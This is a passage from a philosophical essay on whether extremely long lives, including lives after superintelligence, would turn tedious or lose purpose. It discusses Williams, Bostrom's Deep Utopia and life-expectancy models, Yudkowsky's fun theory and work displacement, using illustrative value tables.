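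If the life on offer is long but finite, we can calculate whether it is worth the risk of tedium. In this invented example, an interesting year is worth 1, tedium sets in after 1,000 years for people prone to it, and they can't end their lives early. The last column shows how likely a person must be to stay interested for the long life to be a better bet than an ordinary one worth 100.

| Length of life | Value of a tedious year | Total value if tedium sets in | Chance of staying interested that is needed |
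|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 years | −0.1 | 100 | Anything above zero |
| 1,000,000 years | −0.1 | −98,900 | About 9% |
| 10,000 years | −10 | −89,000 | 90% |
| 1,000,000 years | −10 | −9,989,000 | About 91% |

If tedium is only mildly bad, the bet is attractive even to someone who thinks she will probably get bored, but if it is terrible, she needs to be almost sure she won't. Making the life a hundred times as long changes how sure she needs to be much less than making the tedium a hundred times as bad. If she could end her life when she chose, as EM did, she could limit the loss in every row.

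Michael Hauskeller defends a still weaker version of the argument. He doesn't dispute the critics' claim that people might never run out of things to live for. On his reading, Williams needs to claim only that running out is not unthinkable, and that anyone who does will have died too late. This claim fits Williams's demand for something that makes boredom unthinkable, and it is hard to deny. But we learn very little from it about how likely the bad outcome is, which we would need to know to compare futures.

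Argument may not be able to settle the disagreement over premise 3. Burley (2009) concludes in *Immortality and Meaning* that neither side has firm grounds for its claims, and in his earlier paper he cites Adrian Moore's suggestion that the two sides differ in temperament. But the critics have the better case against Williams's own claim, because he says that everyone must run out, and one person who never did would prove him wrong.

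### How bad is EM's condition?

If Williams is right about EM, it still isn't clear that she is an example of persistent mild disvalue. Gorman takes her boredom to be intolerable, so that each further year is bad for her. Such boredom is not mild, and it may not persist, because it gives people a strong reason to stop taking the elixir.

But Williams also describes EM as indifferent and cold, and indifference may not be bad for the person who has it. Someone with no categorical desires has no reason to go on living, but she doesn't necessarily have a reason to stop. Her life could be exactly at the zero point. By the definition in *The Unengaged Mind*, she is bored only if she wants to be doing something satisfying. Gorman imagines an Eternally Sleeping Beauty who has never formed any categorical desires, and who surely isn't bored. Premise 4 therefore needs a further claim about how people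 feel when their desires run out, and *The Makropulos Case* supports that claim mainly with the example of EM.

A life without categorical desires could even be pleasant. Burley quotes Christine Overall's remark that an immortal dog would probably be happy to wake up every day to breakfast and a walk. He doubts that a person could find such a life desirable on reflection, but his objection is that it leaves too much out. If a person were as content as the dog, her life would lack many goods but contain nothing bad, like the lives of Parfit's contented listeners to muzak.

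EM's life would be mildly bad only if some of her conditional desires still gave her a little pleasure and her restlessness slightly outweighed it. That is possible, but nothing in Williams's argument suggests that people who run out of things to live for would reach that state and stay in it.

Williams may describe a more likely mild harm in a passage that most of his readers overlook. He says that if EM's character never changed but her experiences were very varied, she would have to withdraw from them to remain who she is. Behrendt connects this with older people's complaint that things are getting worse as neighborhood shops close, printed books disappear, and people misuse words. They feel annoyance and discomfort rather than tedium, and most of the changes are small and don't stop anyone from living well. Behrendt argues that this attitude can grow until a person sees nothing worth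 doing in the future. But if it stayed mild, someone who spent a thousand years irritated by each new generation's slang and otherwise enjoyed her friends and work would have a good life with a chronic mild bad in it.

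## Whether changing or forgetting could keep a long life from tedium

Elina Makropulos changed her circumstances many times. Tsuruta's *The Makropulos Case Reconsidered* lists the names she used in Prague, Spain and Russia, and mentions her many partners and twenty children. But she kept her character and her memory. After three centuries she could still describe the voices of long-dead singers and the sweaty hands of the French revolutionary Marat. If her interests had changed too, or if she had forgotten more, she might not have become bored.

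In the second half of his dilemma, Williams asks why EM should now want a future life if she would have to become very different to stay interested in it. Gorman uses Fischer's names for Williams's two requirements. The identity condition is that the person who lives on is still me, and the attractiveness condition is that the life suits my present aims.

Suppose a cellist learns that in five hundred years she will be happily absorbed in breeding racehorses and indifferent to music. She may accept that the horse breeder will be her and still see no reason to look forward to that life. Her favorite pupil may share all her musical aims but is a different person.

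Both conditions matter to someone deciding whether to take an elixir, but they matter much less when we judge how good a future is for the people in it. The horse breeder isn't bored, and her life goes no worse because a cellist centuries earlier would have found it unappealing. (A desire theorist who counts outgrown desires might disagree.) So if people stay interested by changing, the second half of the dilemma gives us no reason to expect persistent mild disvalue.

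Some philosophers think that having the same living body is enough to remain the same person over time, while others require continuity of memory and character. The table shows whether three ways of staying interested meet Williams's conditions.

| Case | Same person? | Suited to present aims? |
|---|---|---|
| Interests change slowly over centuries | Yes | For a while, and for longer if some central desires last |
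| Periodic loss of memory | Yes if the body is enough, doubtful otherwise | Often, because old interests return |
| A series of separate lives | Only if the body is enough | Hardly at all |

### Slow change

In a later essay that Gorman quotes, Williams wrote that some changes would put a person's future "over the horizon of his interest". He added that the person might regain interest if he could see how one change would lead to the next. The cellist, for example, may find horse breeding less strange if she learns that she will first study how animals respond to music, and then train horses. People already accept such changes in ordinary lives. A student with no interest in children may be glad to think that she will one day be a devoted grandmother.

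Tsuruta's example of a more sudden change is the French philosopher Simone Weil, who wrote that in Assisi in 1937 something stronger than she was made her kneel for the first time in her life. Her religious beliefs changed radically, but Tsuruta thinks she remained the same person and made the change part of her life story. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that Weil had any reason to look forward to the change, since people can tell a coherent story about almost any past. Williams doubted that the idea of a coherent life story helps anyone lead a life.

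Seeing how one change leads to the next isn't enough either, since people can slide into addiction by small, understandable steps. Suppose someone would also welcome each change. At 30 she is glad to think of her life at 60, at 60 she is glad to think of her life at 90, and so on. At every age she has reason to live another thirty years, and that is enough to keep her from tedium, even if she has no reason at 30 to want her life at 3,000.

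She would have more reason to want the distant future if some of her central desires lasted while others came and went. Over five centuries, she might lose interest in chess, opera and gardening but go on wanting to understand the world and to look after the people around her. Tsuruta argues that such pursuits don't run out, because nobody does anything perfectly. Someone who practiced the piano for ten hours a day for a hundred years still couldn't play just like Glenn Gould, and Monet kept returning to his water lilies.

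The difficulty is to find a desire that is neither too specific nor too general. A desire to hear every Mozart opera will eventually be satisfied, while a desire to do something interesting will last but won't guide her choices. Williams similarly thought that the bare desire to stay alive needed support from a desire for something else. Wanting to understand the world or to care for others seems to fall in between. Millions of people share these desires, so they may do little to keep her recognizably herself. But the attractiveness condition requires only a suitable connection with her present aims, which other people can share.

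### Forgetting

Gorman suggests that someone who gave up the piano a thousand years ago might take it up again with fresh excitement. Whether this would prevent tedium depends on how fast people forget. Suppose that a person has N pursuits, that each holds her interest for T years, and that her interest in a pursuit revives after R years away from it. By the time she has worked through all the others, she has been away from the first one for (N − 1) × T years. She therefore never runs out if

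(N − 1) × T ≥ R

With 20 pursuits of 15 years each, she is away from each one for 285 years. If her interest takes a thousand years to revive, she will be interested for 300 years out of every 1,015, or about 30% of the time. She would need 68 pursuits to be interested all the time.

Gorman doubts that memory would fade so conveniently, because people may forget the most interesting features of a pursuit last. Gorman also thinks that some people, though not all, would find it futile to repeat what they had already exhausted. Forgetting might not protect them from this feeling, because a thoughtful person who knew she was ten thousand years old would realize that she had probably been through her latest enthusiasm before.

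Forgetting also destroys what a person has built up. If the pianist forgets all her music between periods of study, she never gets beyond what she can learn in fifteen years. Someone who forgets her friends can enjoy getting to know them again, but they lose a friend who knew them. She also loses the chance to make sense of her past. Tsuruta cites David Velleman's view that a misfortune can take on a better meaning if the person later learns from it, which she can't do if she has forgotten it.

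On some accounts, enough forgetting might end the person's life. In *In Praise of Boredom* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a small fear that he might one day understand intelligence so fully that every new problem would seem the same. He would then have to choose between eternal boredom and erasing both the knowledge and the memories that led to it. He says the second choice would more or less destroy his existence as Eliezer, though he doesn't think this is the most likely outcome.

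How much people lose by forgetting depends on what they forget. A reader who forgets who committed the murder in a detective story loses almost nothing and can enjoy the book again, but forgetting thirty years of marriage would be a great loss. Selective forgetting would therefore work best for small pleasures that people use up. It is less promising for friendships and large projects, where much of the value comes from what people remember.

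### A series of separate lives

If a person instead lost all her memories and her character every hundred years, and grew up again in the same body, she would be no more likely to exhaust her interests than anyone else in their first century. EM's changes of name and country did not have this effect, because she kept her memories and her character.

But nothing the person cares about now would carry over to the next life, except by coincidence. If identity requires memory and character, she would die every hundred years and someone new would take her place. If keeping the same body is enough for identity, she would survive, but it is hard to see why she should prefer this to dying and having someone else be born.

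On the total view, the difference doesn't affect the value of the future. Ten equally good lives of a hundred years have the same total value whether they happen in one body or in ten. Serial lives could therefore keep a future free of this kind of tedium, even though few people would have much reason to want such lives for themselves.

### Removing or adjusting boredom

If some people would never find life tedious, as Gorman allows, technology might be able to make other people the same way. *Against Against Boredom*, a LessWrong post, responds to one such proposal, which imagines "editing boredom out of our lives" in a technologically advanced future.

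Defenders of Williams have a good reply. If EM's boredom is an accurate response to having nothing left to care about, then removing it would make her feel better without giving her anything to care about, just as numbing a broken leg relieves the pain without mending the bone.

Even so, feeling better matters a great deal here. In the earlier table of four futures, the mildly bad life had 1 unit of goods and 1.5 of bads. If all the bads were boredom, removing them would raise that life from −0.5 to 1, and the good life with a chronic mild bad from 5.5 to 6. Neither person would gain any goods, and the first would still have a very large shortfall.

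Removing boredom could also deprive people of some of the goods they have. Boredom prompts people to look for something better, so someone who couldn't feel it might play a trivial game for a thousand years and never make a friend. It might be safer to adjust boredom so that worthwhile projects hold people's interest longer. If someone had 20 projects and each held her interest for 150 years instead of 15, she would have enough to do for 3,000 years instead of 300.

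*Against Against Boredom* mainly objects that removing boredom would serve our feelings rather than our wellbeing. The post illustrates this with a toy moral theory in which an agent chooses actions by how many future states it will be able to reach. Under this theory, someone who is content to do one thing forever could be missing a great deal. A hedonist will reply that wellbeing consists of feelings. Others may doubt that having many options is valuable in itself, since all the options might be dull.

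*Against Against Boredom* also proposes, more practically, that we could prevent boredom without removing the capacity for it, as we do with pain, by filling the world with interesting things. It even suggests that unrestricted internet access is usually enough. The comparison with pain is sensible, but the internet is a poor example, given Tam and Inzlicht's results on switching between videos.

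### The case for keeping boredom

*Fun Theory*, a LessWrong page, describes fun theory as the study of how to design for fun in a future society. Critics of life extension often treat endless boredom as a decisive objection, so one of the field's questions is whether we will ever run out of fun. *In Praise of Boredom* is part of Yudkowsky's series of essays on fun theory. He lists boredom, sympathy and consciousness as the three most important human qualities, and says that if we lost any one of them, we would lose most of the expected value of the future.

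Yudkowsky wants people to keep the disposition that makes them tire of repetition, though he doesn't want them to spend their time bored. He makes exceptions for very low-level activities, such as breathing, which can repeat without harm, and for very high-level ones, such as changing one's beliefs in response to evidence, which leave room for an immense variety of specific activities. In between, he thinks people should seek novelty, meaning something to learn that their earlier insights don't cover. Changing the colors in a video game isn't enough. The exception for high-level activities supports the idea that central desires can last, because someone can keep wanting to understand the world while always learning something new.

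Yudkowsky argues that intelligence doesn't guarantee a taste for novelty. Any efficient agent has to explore, but it can do most of its exploring early and then forever use the best method it has found. An AI that wanted only paperclips would spend less and less time looking for better ways to make them as improvements became harder to find. An alien civilization without our kind of boredom might play the most exciting level of the most exciting game over and over, perhaps while unconscious machines searched for a better one. Or it might turn itself into "orgasmium", matter that does nothing but feel pleasure. Humans probably evolved boredom because exploring was useful, but Yudkowsky thinks we now value novelty for its own sake.

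A hedonist can reply that the thousandth repetition of an experience is worth as much as the first if it feels as good. One commenter on the essay saw no reason why we shouldn't become orgasmium once we had met our other obligations, such as preventing suffering elsewhere.

The disagreement comes from two effects that repetition might have. It might make an experience less pleasant, which technology could perhaps prevent. It might also make the experience less valuable even if it stays just as pleasant. Yudkowsky's argument requires this second effect, which the hedonist denies. Suppose an experience is worth 1 unit and someone has it a million times with no loss of pleasure. The hedonist counts a million units of value, while someone who thinks exact repetition adds nothing counts one.

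It isn't always clear what counts as repetition, either. Timothy Chappell, whom Gorman quotes, asks whether someone who climbs the same mountain twice is repeating herself, and thinks that yes and no are equally good answers. Tsuruta points out that Kant took the same walk every day, but must have noticed different flowers and thought about different problems. Other commenters on Yudkowsky's essay objected that many people happily go bowling or play Mario Kart thousands of times. These people may need much less novelty than he does, but none of them has lived long enough to show whether they would still enjoy these games after a thousand years.

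If Yudkowsky is right, a future of repeated bliss is far less valuable than it could be. But nobody in it is bored, so it contains no persistent mild disvalue. His argument is a reason to be careful about how we prevent boredom, but it doesn't show that boredom is likely.

### Tedium and the value of extra years

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, treats extra years of life as a major benefit of superintelligence. He supposes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. With superintelligence, medicine might keep everyone's death rate as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that launching superintelligence kills everyone immediately, launching it increases life expectancy when

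(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%.

Bostrom makes no deduction for tedium here or in his more elaborate models. Some of those models make life after superintelligence two or ten times as good as life now, but its quality doesn't fall with age. Others give each additional year less value than the last. With his middle setting, and ignoring his other adjustments, the 1,400th year counts about 40% as much as the 40th. This discount reflects people's reluctance to gamble with the years they already have, but it never gives an extra year negative value.

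Bostrom also discusses the "full cup" view, on which people gain little from living much beyond seventy. He rejects it because he thinks it confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with age. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that life is worth having at 80, but it provides little evidence about life at 800. Yudkowsky wonders whether people tolerate repetition better as they age because they have less time left to use anything new they discover. If so, people with centuries ahead of them might stay as easily bored as the young.

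The table adds tedium to Bostrom's simplest model. Each interesting year is worth 1, tedium begins a fixed time after the launch, and people can't end their lives early. The last column gives the highest risk of immediate death at which launching is still better than 40 ordinary years.

| Tedium begins after | Value of a tedious year | Expected value of the long life | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
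| Never | – | 1,400 | 97% |
| 300 years | 0 | 270 | 85% |
| 300 years | −0.1 | 157 | 75% |
| 300 years | −0.25 | −12 | None |
| 100 years | 0 | 97 | 59% |

If tedious years have no value, Bostrom's conclusion still holds in a weaker form. If they are even mildly bad, they can cancel out the good years because so many of them follow. But many of his models also discount the future, typically by 3% a year. At that rate, years more than three centuries after the launch contribute only about 0.01% of the total value, so tedium that began at that point would hardly affect the result.

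When Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he emphasized that other important factors would also affect an overall judgment. So the paper's omission of tedium doesn't imply that long lives wouldn't become tedious.

### New people

Bostrom's calculation counts only people who already exist, so it leaves out births. People born into an old civilization still experience everything for the first time. How common tedium is therefore depends on how many people have lived long enough to reach it.

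Suppose that births balance deaths, that the death rate is the same at every age, and that everyone finds life tedious from age A onwards. If life expectancy is L, the share of the population living in tedium is

e^(−A/L)

EM thought people were meant to live no longer than a hundred years, or perhaps a hundred and thirty. The table uses her higher figure and two later ages.

| Tedium begins at age | Life expectancy 300 | Life expectancy 1,400 | Life expectancy 100,000 |
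|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 65% | 91% | over 99% |
| 1,000 | 4% | 49% | 99% |
| 10,000 | almost 0 | 0.08% | 90% |

These shares stay the same whether the civilization lasts ten thousand years or a billion. If tedium begins at age 1,000, a civilization whose members live 300 years on average will always have a few bored people, while in one whose members average 100,000 years, almost everyone will be bored. Better medicine could therefore make the problem worse, unless something else keeps the old interested.

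Longer lives also mean fewer births in a steady population. With 10 billion people, there would be about 7 million births a year if life expectancy were 1,400 years, and only 100,000 if it were 100,000 years. A growing population would have a larger share of young people. Growth of 0.1% a year would lower the 49% in the middle of the table to about 18%. But at that rate the population would be about 22,000 times as large after ten thousand years, so growth can't keep that percentage down for long.

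New people may also help the old stay interested. Tsuruta has outlived many cats and expects to outlive her present five. She loves each one, grieves when it dies, and then meets new ones. She suggests that an immortal could do the same with human friends and partners. This addresses EM's isolation better than her boredom, since EM had many partners and was still bored. Tsuruta's suggestion also assumes a single immortal living among mortals. If everyone lived for 100,000 years, only one person in a thousand would be under a hundred, and most people would have few chances to befriend someone that young.

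Turnover may offer little comfort to someone who cares about particular people, because in a steady population it requires people to die. It also helps only with tedium that comes from having exhausted one's desires, whereas the violinist who sees no point in learning to play, because machines play better, could be bored at twenty.

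## Stagnation and loss of purpose among contented people

Suppose a treatment could stop the violinist from feeling bored. Boredom combines an unpleasant feeling with an unmet wish. The treatment could remove only the unpleasant feeling, leaving her with a calm, permanent wish to play music that somebody needs. Or it could remove the wish as well, so that she happily plays the same three easy tunes every day for a thousand years.

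A hedonist sees nothing bad in either life. A desire theorist will probably object to the first, because the violinist still has a frustrated desire. Many desire theorists think a frustrated desire can be bad for people who never feel the frustration, such as a novelist who dies believing that her unread books sold well. On this view, a future full of people like the violinist would contain persistent mild disvalue even if nobody in it felt bored. The second treatment leaves no frustrated desire. An objective-list theorist will think both lives lack achievement and growth, but the absence of these goods is not itself disvalue.

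Even if a thousand years of three tunes is objectively boring, Williams's account of EM gives a reason to doubt that it is bad when nobody feels bored. The boredom he describes is an unpleasant response to an absence of value, and the absence itself adds nothing bad. The life of someone who never feels bored therefore has very little in it, which puts it near zero rather than below.

Deception is a better candidate for a bad that nobody feels. In Bi (2025), *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom imagines a robot that replaces a parent so perfectly that nobody notices. He suggests that for people who care about truth in relationships, this "might already be a disvalue". The child lacks a real parent and has a false belief about who is looking after her. So a contented future could contain unfelt bads if people were deceived, but repetition or idleness alone wouldn't produce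 them.

### Redundancy in *Deep Utopia*

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) asks what people would live for if superintelligence arrived safely and humanity used it well. He calls this condition "post-instrumental" because human effort would serve no practical purpose. People could also reshape human nature as they liked.

As Hammerton (2024) explains in a review of *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom distinguishes two degrees of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, machines do nearly all paid work. In deep redundancy, people no longer need to work even on themselves. Nanobots could exercise their muscles while they slept, and AI could edit new skills directly into their brains. A violinist would have two reasons to stop practicing, since machines would play better than she does and she could acquire their technique overnight.

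People could lose their sense of purpose without having everything they want. In *The path to utopia* (2024), a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, Bostrom describes two billionaires who each want the largest yacht in the world. No amount of economic growth could satisfy both, but if AI does every job better and more cheaply, neither can get a larger yacht by working. Bostrom compares practical necessities, such as paying the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape. He asks whether people who no longer faced these necessities would become "contented pleasure blobs".

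He thinks a culture of leisure could deal with shallow redundancy. For deep redundancy, he describes a good life one element at a time, starting with pleasure. He suspects that many people who look down on pleasure would change their minds if they could sample the kinds advanced technology could offer. He then adds "experience texture", which gives people something to take pleasure in, such as beauty or understanding.

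The next element is artificial purpose. Golfers adopt the arbitrary goal of getting a ball into eighteen holes, along with a rule against carrying it there by hand. A rule against asking the AI could protect any other activity in the same way.

Other people can supply purposes that are less arbitrary. If a friend you care about wants you to do something yourself, no machine can do it for you. A religious community might not consider its traditions continued if robots performed the rites. Bostrom also expects people to notice "quiet values", such as honoring ancestors or giving one's life a beautiful shape. He compares them to stars, which are invisible in the daytime because the sun is so much brighter. He thinks people could reasonably give these values more weight once nobody had urgent needs.

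Technology could prevent people from feeling bored, so Bostrom is more interested in whether their lives would be objectively boring. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia* quotes him comparing life in a civilization that can't develop any further to a kaleidoscope, whose patterns keep changing although its parts and rules stay the same. He also doubts that every good depends on novelty. People might run out of profound truths they can grasp, but someone's 162,330th cup of tea, on her 200th birthday, may be as good as one she drank a century earlier. And if an interesting life required learning as fast as possible, nothing in adulthood would be as interesting as a toy xylophone was at age one.

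### Would these sources of value survive?

Astral Codex Ten's review of Bostrom doubts that sport would survive. If a computer could predict from people's genes and training exactly how much they could lift, a weightlifting contest would only show who had never missed a training session. Religion might also suffer, because if a superintelligence worked out which religion was true, going to church might feel like a routine obligation. The review finds some of Bostrom's proposed purposes gimmicky, such as pledging to be sad unless someone else climbs Everest. It prefers his passing suggestion of zones where utopian technology doesn't work and a climber who falls can't call for rescue.

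Predictions of results need not spoil sport, since weightlifters could agree not to look at them, just as people who have recorded a football match avoid hearing the score. The mystery of religion would be harder to preserve, because a believer who suspects that the answer is available may find it hard not to ask. Losing either the excitement of sport or the mystery of religion would mean losing something good, but the contented people in such a future would have plenty of other goods.

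Hammerton makes the more general objection that Bostrom suggests enormous pleasure and beauty might make up for a lack of meaning, but doesn't explain how to weigh these goods against each other. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life requires, among other things, orienting oneself towards the good in a way that produces value. People whose efforts are entirely redundant can't do this. Bostrom replies that loving and appreciating the good might be enough, and that utopia would give people more opportunities for that than they have now.

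Someone who agrees with Metz will find Bostrom's reply too generous, because admiring a rescue is not the same as saving someone. Still, the dispute is about how much meaning the inhabitants' lives would have. Depending on how much weight meaning receives, their lives might be slightly or drastically worse than they could have been. To conclude that the lives were bad, one would have to assign negative value to a lack of meaning, and Metz's requirement, as Hammerton describes it, gives no reason to do so.

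Bayesian Investor's *Deep Utopia* (2024) criticizes Bostrom from the other side, for taking the values of present-day Western academics too seriously. It notes that some Eastern cultures discourage attachment to purpose, which Bostrom mentions only briefly. Bostrom does point to children and retired people, who live well without jobs. The reviewer expects his own feelings about purpose would change greatly over millions of years. If people could outgrow the need for purpose, even the shortfall from losing it might be small.

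Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* collects complaints that *Deep Utopia* surveys possible answers without settling on one. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that he wanted to prepare readers to think about the question for themselves, not to defend a thesis. Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* points out that the book never explores how nonhuman minds would fare, which is a more important omission for anyone comparing whole futures. If most future minds are digital, human examples such as golf and grandparents may tell us little about them.

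### Losing work when there are other things to do

Most people would face shallow redundancy first, and many writers think they would cope. In *Work and meaning in the age of AI* (2023), the economist Daniel Susskind discusses the common claim that paid work gives people a sense of purpose and direction as well as an income. He thinks this connection depends on time and place, and that people may find meaning in whatever they spend most of their time doing, which at present is work.

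The philosopher John Danaher goes further and argues that work is generally bad for people, partly because most jobs involve hierarchy and little freedom. He thinks hobbies and volunteering can provide everything good about a job, including excellence, community and status. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh points out that if jobs were the only thing of value, we ought to smoke more, because treating the resulting illnesses would create jobs.

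In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) accepts that there are sources of meaning other than work, and perhaps better ones. But he argues that people who lose their work can't easily make use of them, and calls this the accessibility problem.

Part of the problem is social. Where a job is a sign of respectability, people who lose theirs may come to see themselves as failures. They also lose an organized way of contributing to society, which a hobby rarely provides. The rest comes from people's histories. On what Scripter calls a thin account of meaning, a life has meaning if the person has the right attitudes now. On a thick account, meaning comes from commitments, projects and an identity built up over time. Scripter draws on Williams's idea of a ground project, an undertaking that grows out of a categorical desire and gives someone's life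 much of its point.

Suppose self-driving trucks replace truckers within a few years. A trucker who has made life on the road part of who he is can't become a devoted painter just by deciding to, however good painting is. The habits and skills that suited him to trucking may even make it harder to enjoy anything else. Scripter calls the sudden loss of a source of meaning in someone's life a "meaning whack", and the loss of a whole kind of source a "meaning wipe". The trucker suffers both, because he loses his job and there are no similar jobs to move to.

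This explains why other available activities may not console him. His loss is also more than a shortfall, because he grieves, which is bad on a hedonist view, and still wants to drive, which is bad on a desire view. Nor may the loss be mild. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who link the disappearance of working-class jobs in the United States to deaths of despair.

But Scripter's argument covers only the transition away from work. He accepts the philosopher Harvey Lederman's point that later generations who never knew work may have nothing to lament. The transition could be longer than Scripter has in mind, because people who remember work might live very long lives. At the life expectancy of 1,400 years that Bostrom uses in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, half of the last workers would still be alive after about 970 years. Even if none of them ever got over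 the loss, those 970 years would be less than 0.1% of a million-year future.

A thick account also gives some reason for optimism about the people born later. They would have histories too, of games, crafts and relationships instead of jobs. A woman who has spent sixty years learning to carve wood has the kind of commitment that Scripter describes, even if no one ever paid her.

Deep redundancy threatens these activities to different degrees. Games are fairly safe, because their rules already exclude shortcuts. Crafts are safe where people care who made the thing. Spencer Greenberg, host of Clearer Thinking, gives the example of a wedding speech. The couple may be disappointed if a friend lets an AI write the speech without putting any thought into it, even if it is excellent.

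Caring for others is a more vulnerable source of purpose, because Bostrom expects AI to become superhuman at child care too, according to The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work, what’s left*. But he told Bi that relationships are among the likelier sources of purpose to survive, because replacing a parent with a better carer would lose the value of continuing that parent's bond with the child. Parents would still matter to their children, even though the children wouldn't depend on them for survival.

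So later generations would probably lack one real good, the chance to do something useful that would otherwise not get done. They would be badly off only if they wanted that chance and couldn't have it. This is the position of the violinist after the first treatment.

### Virtual worlds as a source of purpose

Ziesche and Yampolskiy, who coined the term "i-risk" for the loss of purpose, have explored the idea that AI could generate a virtual universe for each person, based on whatever gives that person a reason to live. A government could provide such worlds to everyone, as it might provide a basic income. Astral Codex Ten describes an extreme version in which someone tired of bliss could be born in Corsica in 1769 and live as Napoleon, with little or no memory of any other existence.

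A great deal depends on what the inhabitants remember. If they know the world is a simulation and that they could leave, its purposes are artificial, like those of golf. Such purposes may be enough for many people, and they involve no deception. If the inhabitants have forgotten, their purposes feel completely real, but they are wrong about almost everything that matters to them, such as whether the empire they think they are founding exists. An objective-list theorist may count this error as a bad that lasts as long as the simulation does, although it is less troubling if the inhabitants chose it beforehand.

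The other characters in the simulation are a further problem. Greenberg says the simulation would lose much of its meaning for him if the AIs he talked to weren't conscious. Bostrom replies that people might get used to such companions and stop asking whether they are conscious. This is probably true, but it doesn't help a person who wants real company and only believes he has it. If the characters are conscious, then Napoleon's soldiers really suffer as they freeze on the retreat from Moscow, and their suffering is far worse than boredom. Worlds that many people enter willingly would avoid both problems, but they couldn't be tailored as closely to each person. For example, only one participant could be Napoleon.

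Virtual worlds offer a partial answer to the accessibility problem. A displaced trucker might take to simulated driving more easily than to painting. But if he was proud of delivering food that people needed, the simulation would give him only the driving. Scripter quotes Susskind's remark that a basic income can look like "hush money", and people might be even more suspicious of a government that gave redundant citizens imaginary importance.

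### A million good days

Contented lives might also be nearly identical. Forethought includes this among the mistakes that could ruin an otherwise excellent future. A civilization might work out which life is best and then fill the universe with copies of it. This could lose almost all of the possible value if diversity matters, but if it doesn't, insisting on variety would waste resources on second-best lives.

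One way to test whether diversity matters is to compare a million copies of one good day with a million different good days. Each day is worth 1 to the person who lives it, and nobody is bored. One person could live all the days, over about 2,700 years, or a million people could live one each.

If one person lives the same day over and over and forgets it each night, her life seems clearly worse than a life of different days. But this is partly because she never finishes a long book or gets to know anyone well. A fair comparison would make her forget the different days too, so that she woke up somewhere new each morning and never learned anything that lasted. Much of the advantage of the varied life then disappears, which suggests that it came from development rather than variety.

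If a million people in distant galaxies each live one of the days, it is even harder to say who is worse off for the lack of variety, because each person's day is exactly as it would have been if the others hadn't existed. The repetition might still make the universe poorer, just as a library with a million copies of one good novel is poorer than a library with a million different good novels. But that loss wouldn't be bad for anyone in the universe.

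The size of this loss depends on how much value each extra copy adds. The table assumes that each copy is worth a fixed percentage of the one before. The last column applies the same rule to copies of a slightly bad day, worth −0.1.

| Value of each copy relative to the one before | A million copies of the good day | A million copies of the slightly bad day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000,000 | −100,000 |
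| 99.999% | about 100,000 | about −10,000 |
| 99% | 100 | −10 |
| 0% | 1 | −0.1 |

A million different good days are worth 1,000,000 in every row, so a small discount per copy is enough to make the repetitive future nearly worthless. But in the last column of the third row, the same discount means that a million people who have the same slightly bad day count for no more than a hundred people who have different slightly bad days. This can't be right, because the millionth person's day feels just as bad as the first person's.

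We could discount repeated goods but not repeated bads. Suppose that each day contains 6 units of goods and half a unit of boredom, and that each repeat of the goods counts for 99% as much as the one before. A million identical days would then add up to about 600 units of goods and 500,000 of boredom, so a million good days would be a disaster merely because they were alike. On this view, sameness could turn chronic mild bads into a bad future, which seems a good reason to reject the view.

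A simpler approach is to count every day in full and add a bonus for variety. A million copies of a good day are then worth a million times as much as one, and a million different, equally good days are worth more. Repetition loses the bonus, but bad days still count in full. If the best kind of day is worth 10 and a million different days average 8 before the bonus, variety is worth having only if the bonus exceeds 2 per day. This approach still needs a way to measure variety, since two days that differ only in the color of a teacup should add almost no bonus.

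Variety within a single long life also depends on timing. The Independent quotes Bostrom's advice to look for the best trajectory rather than the best state. He told Bi that people with very long lives might want to learn the answers to great questions gradually, saving some for special occasions, because unanswered questions could become scarce.

### Contentment by design

In all these cases, it matters a great deal whether people mind how they live, and a sufficiently advanced civilization could make sure that nobody does. Forethought warns that people might engineer their own preferences, and their children's, so as to be highly satisfied with "tragically mediocre circumstances". According to Astral Codex Ten, people in a deep utopia could even engineer the feeling that their lives were full of meaning.

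Imagine parents who design their children to want only warm food, a familiar tune and a short walk. The children get these things every day for thousands of years and enjoy them. For a hedonist, these lives are good, and how good depends only on how much the children enjoy them. An objective-list theorist will find hardly any goods in them beyond the enjoyment. Desire theorists will disagree among themselves, because they score lives in different ways. If an ordinary person has 100 desires, 70 satisfied and 30 frustrated, and a designed person has 5, all satisfied, then the ordinary person has more satisfied desires but the designed person has a larger share of them satisfied.

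| Method of scoring | Ordinary person | Designed person |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied desires minus frustrated ones | 40 | 5 |
| Share of desires satisfied | 70% | 100% |
| Frustrated desires only, counted as bads | −30 | 0 |

The designed person does much worse by the first method and better by the other two, but never falls below zero. So these lives involve at most a shortfall in value, although it could be enormous.

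People who find this too lenient may feel that being so happy with so little is contemptible. That may be a fair judgment of the parents, and perhaps of the children too, but it isn't a judgment about the children's wellbeing.

Redesigning an adult would be worse. If someone edits a composer so that she no longer wants to compose, her earlier desire goes unfulfilled for the rest of her life. Desire theorists who count past desires can call this bad for her, even if she is now happy. The case is less clear if she asked for the change, because she also wanted to be free of her ambition.

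The subjection of contented servants may be the best example of a bad that could last without being felt. Forethought raises the possibility that owning a digital being with moral status is wrong in itself, even if the being enjoys its life and wants to do its work. Such a wrong need not make the being's life go worse, but an objective-list theorist could reasonably count subjection, like deception, as bad for the being. A future with trillions of cheerful servants might then contain persistent disvalue that none of them could feel. That disvalue would come from their subjection rather than from stagnation or loss of purpose, since their work could be as varied and absorbing as anyone's.

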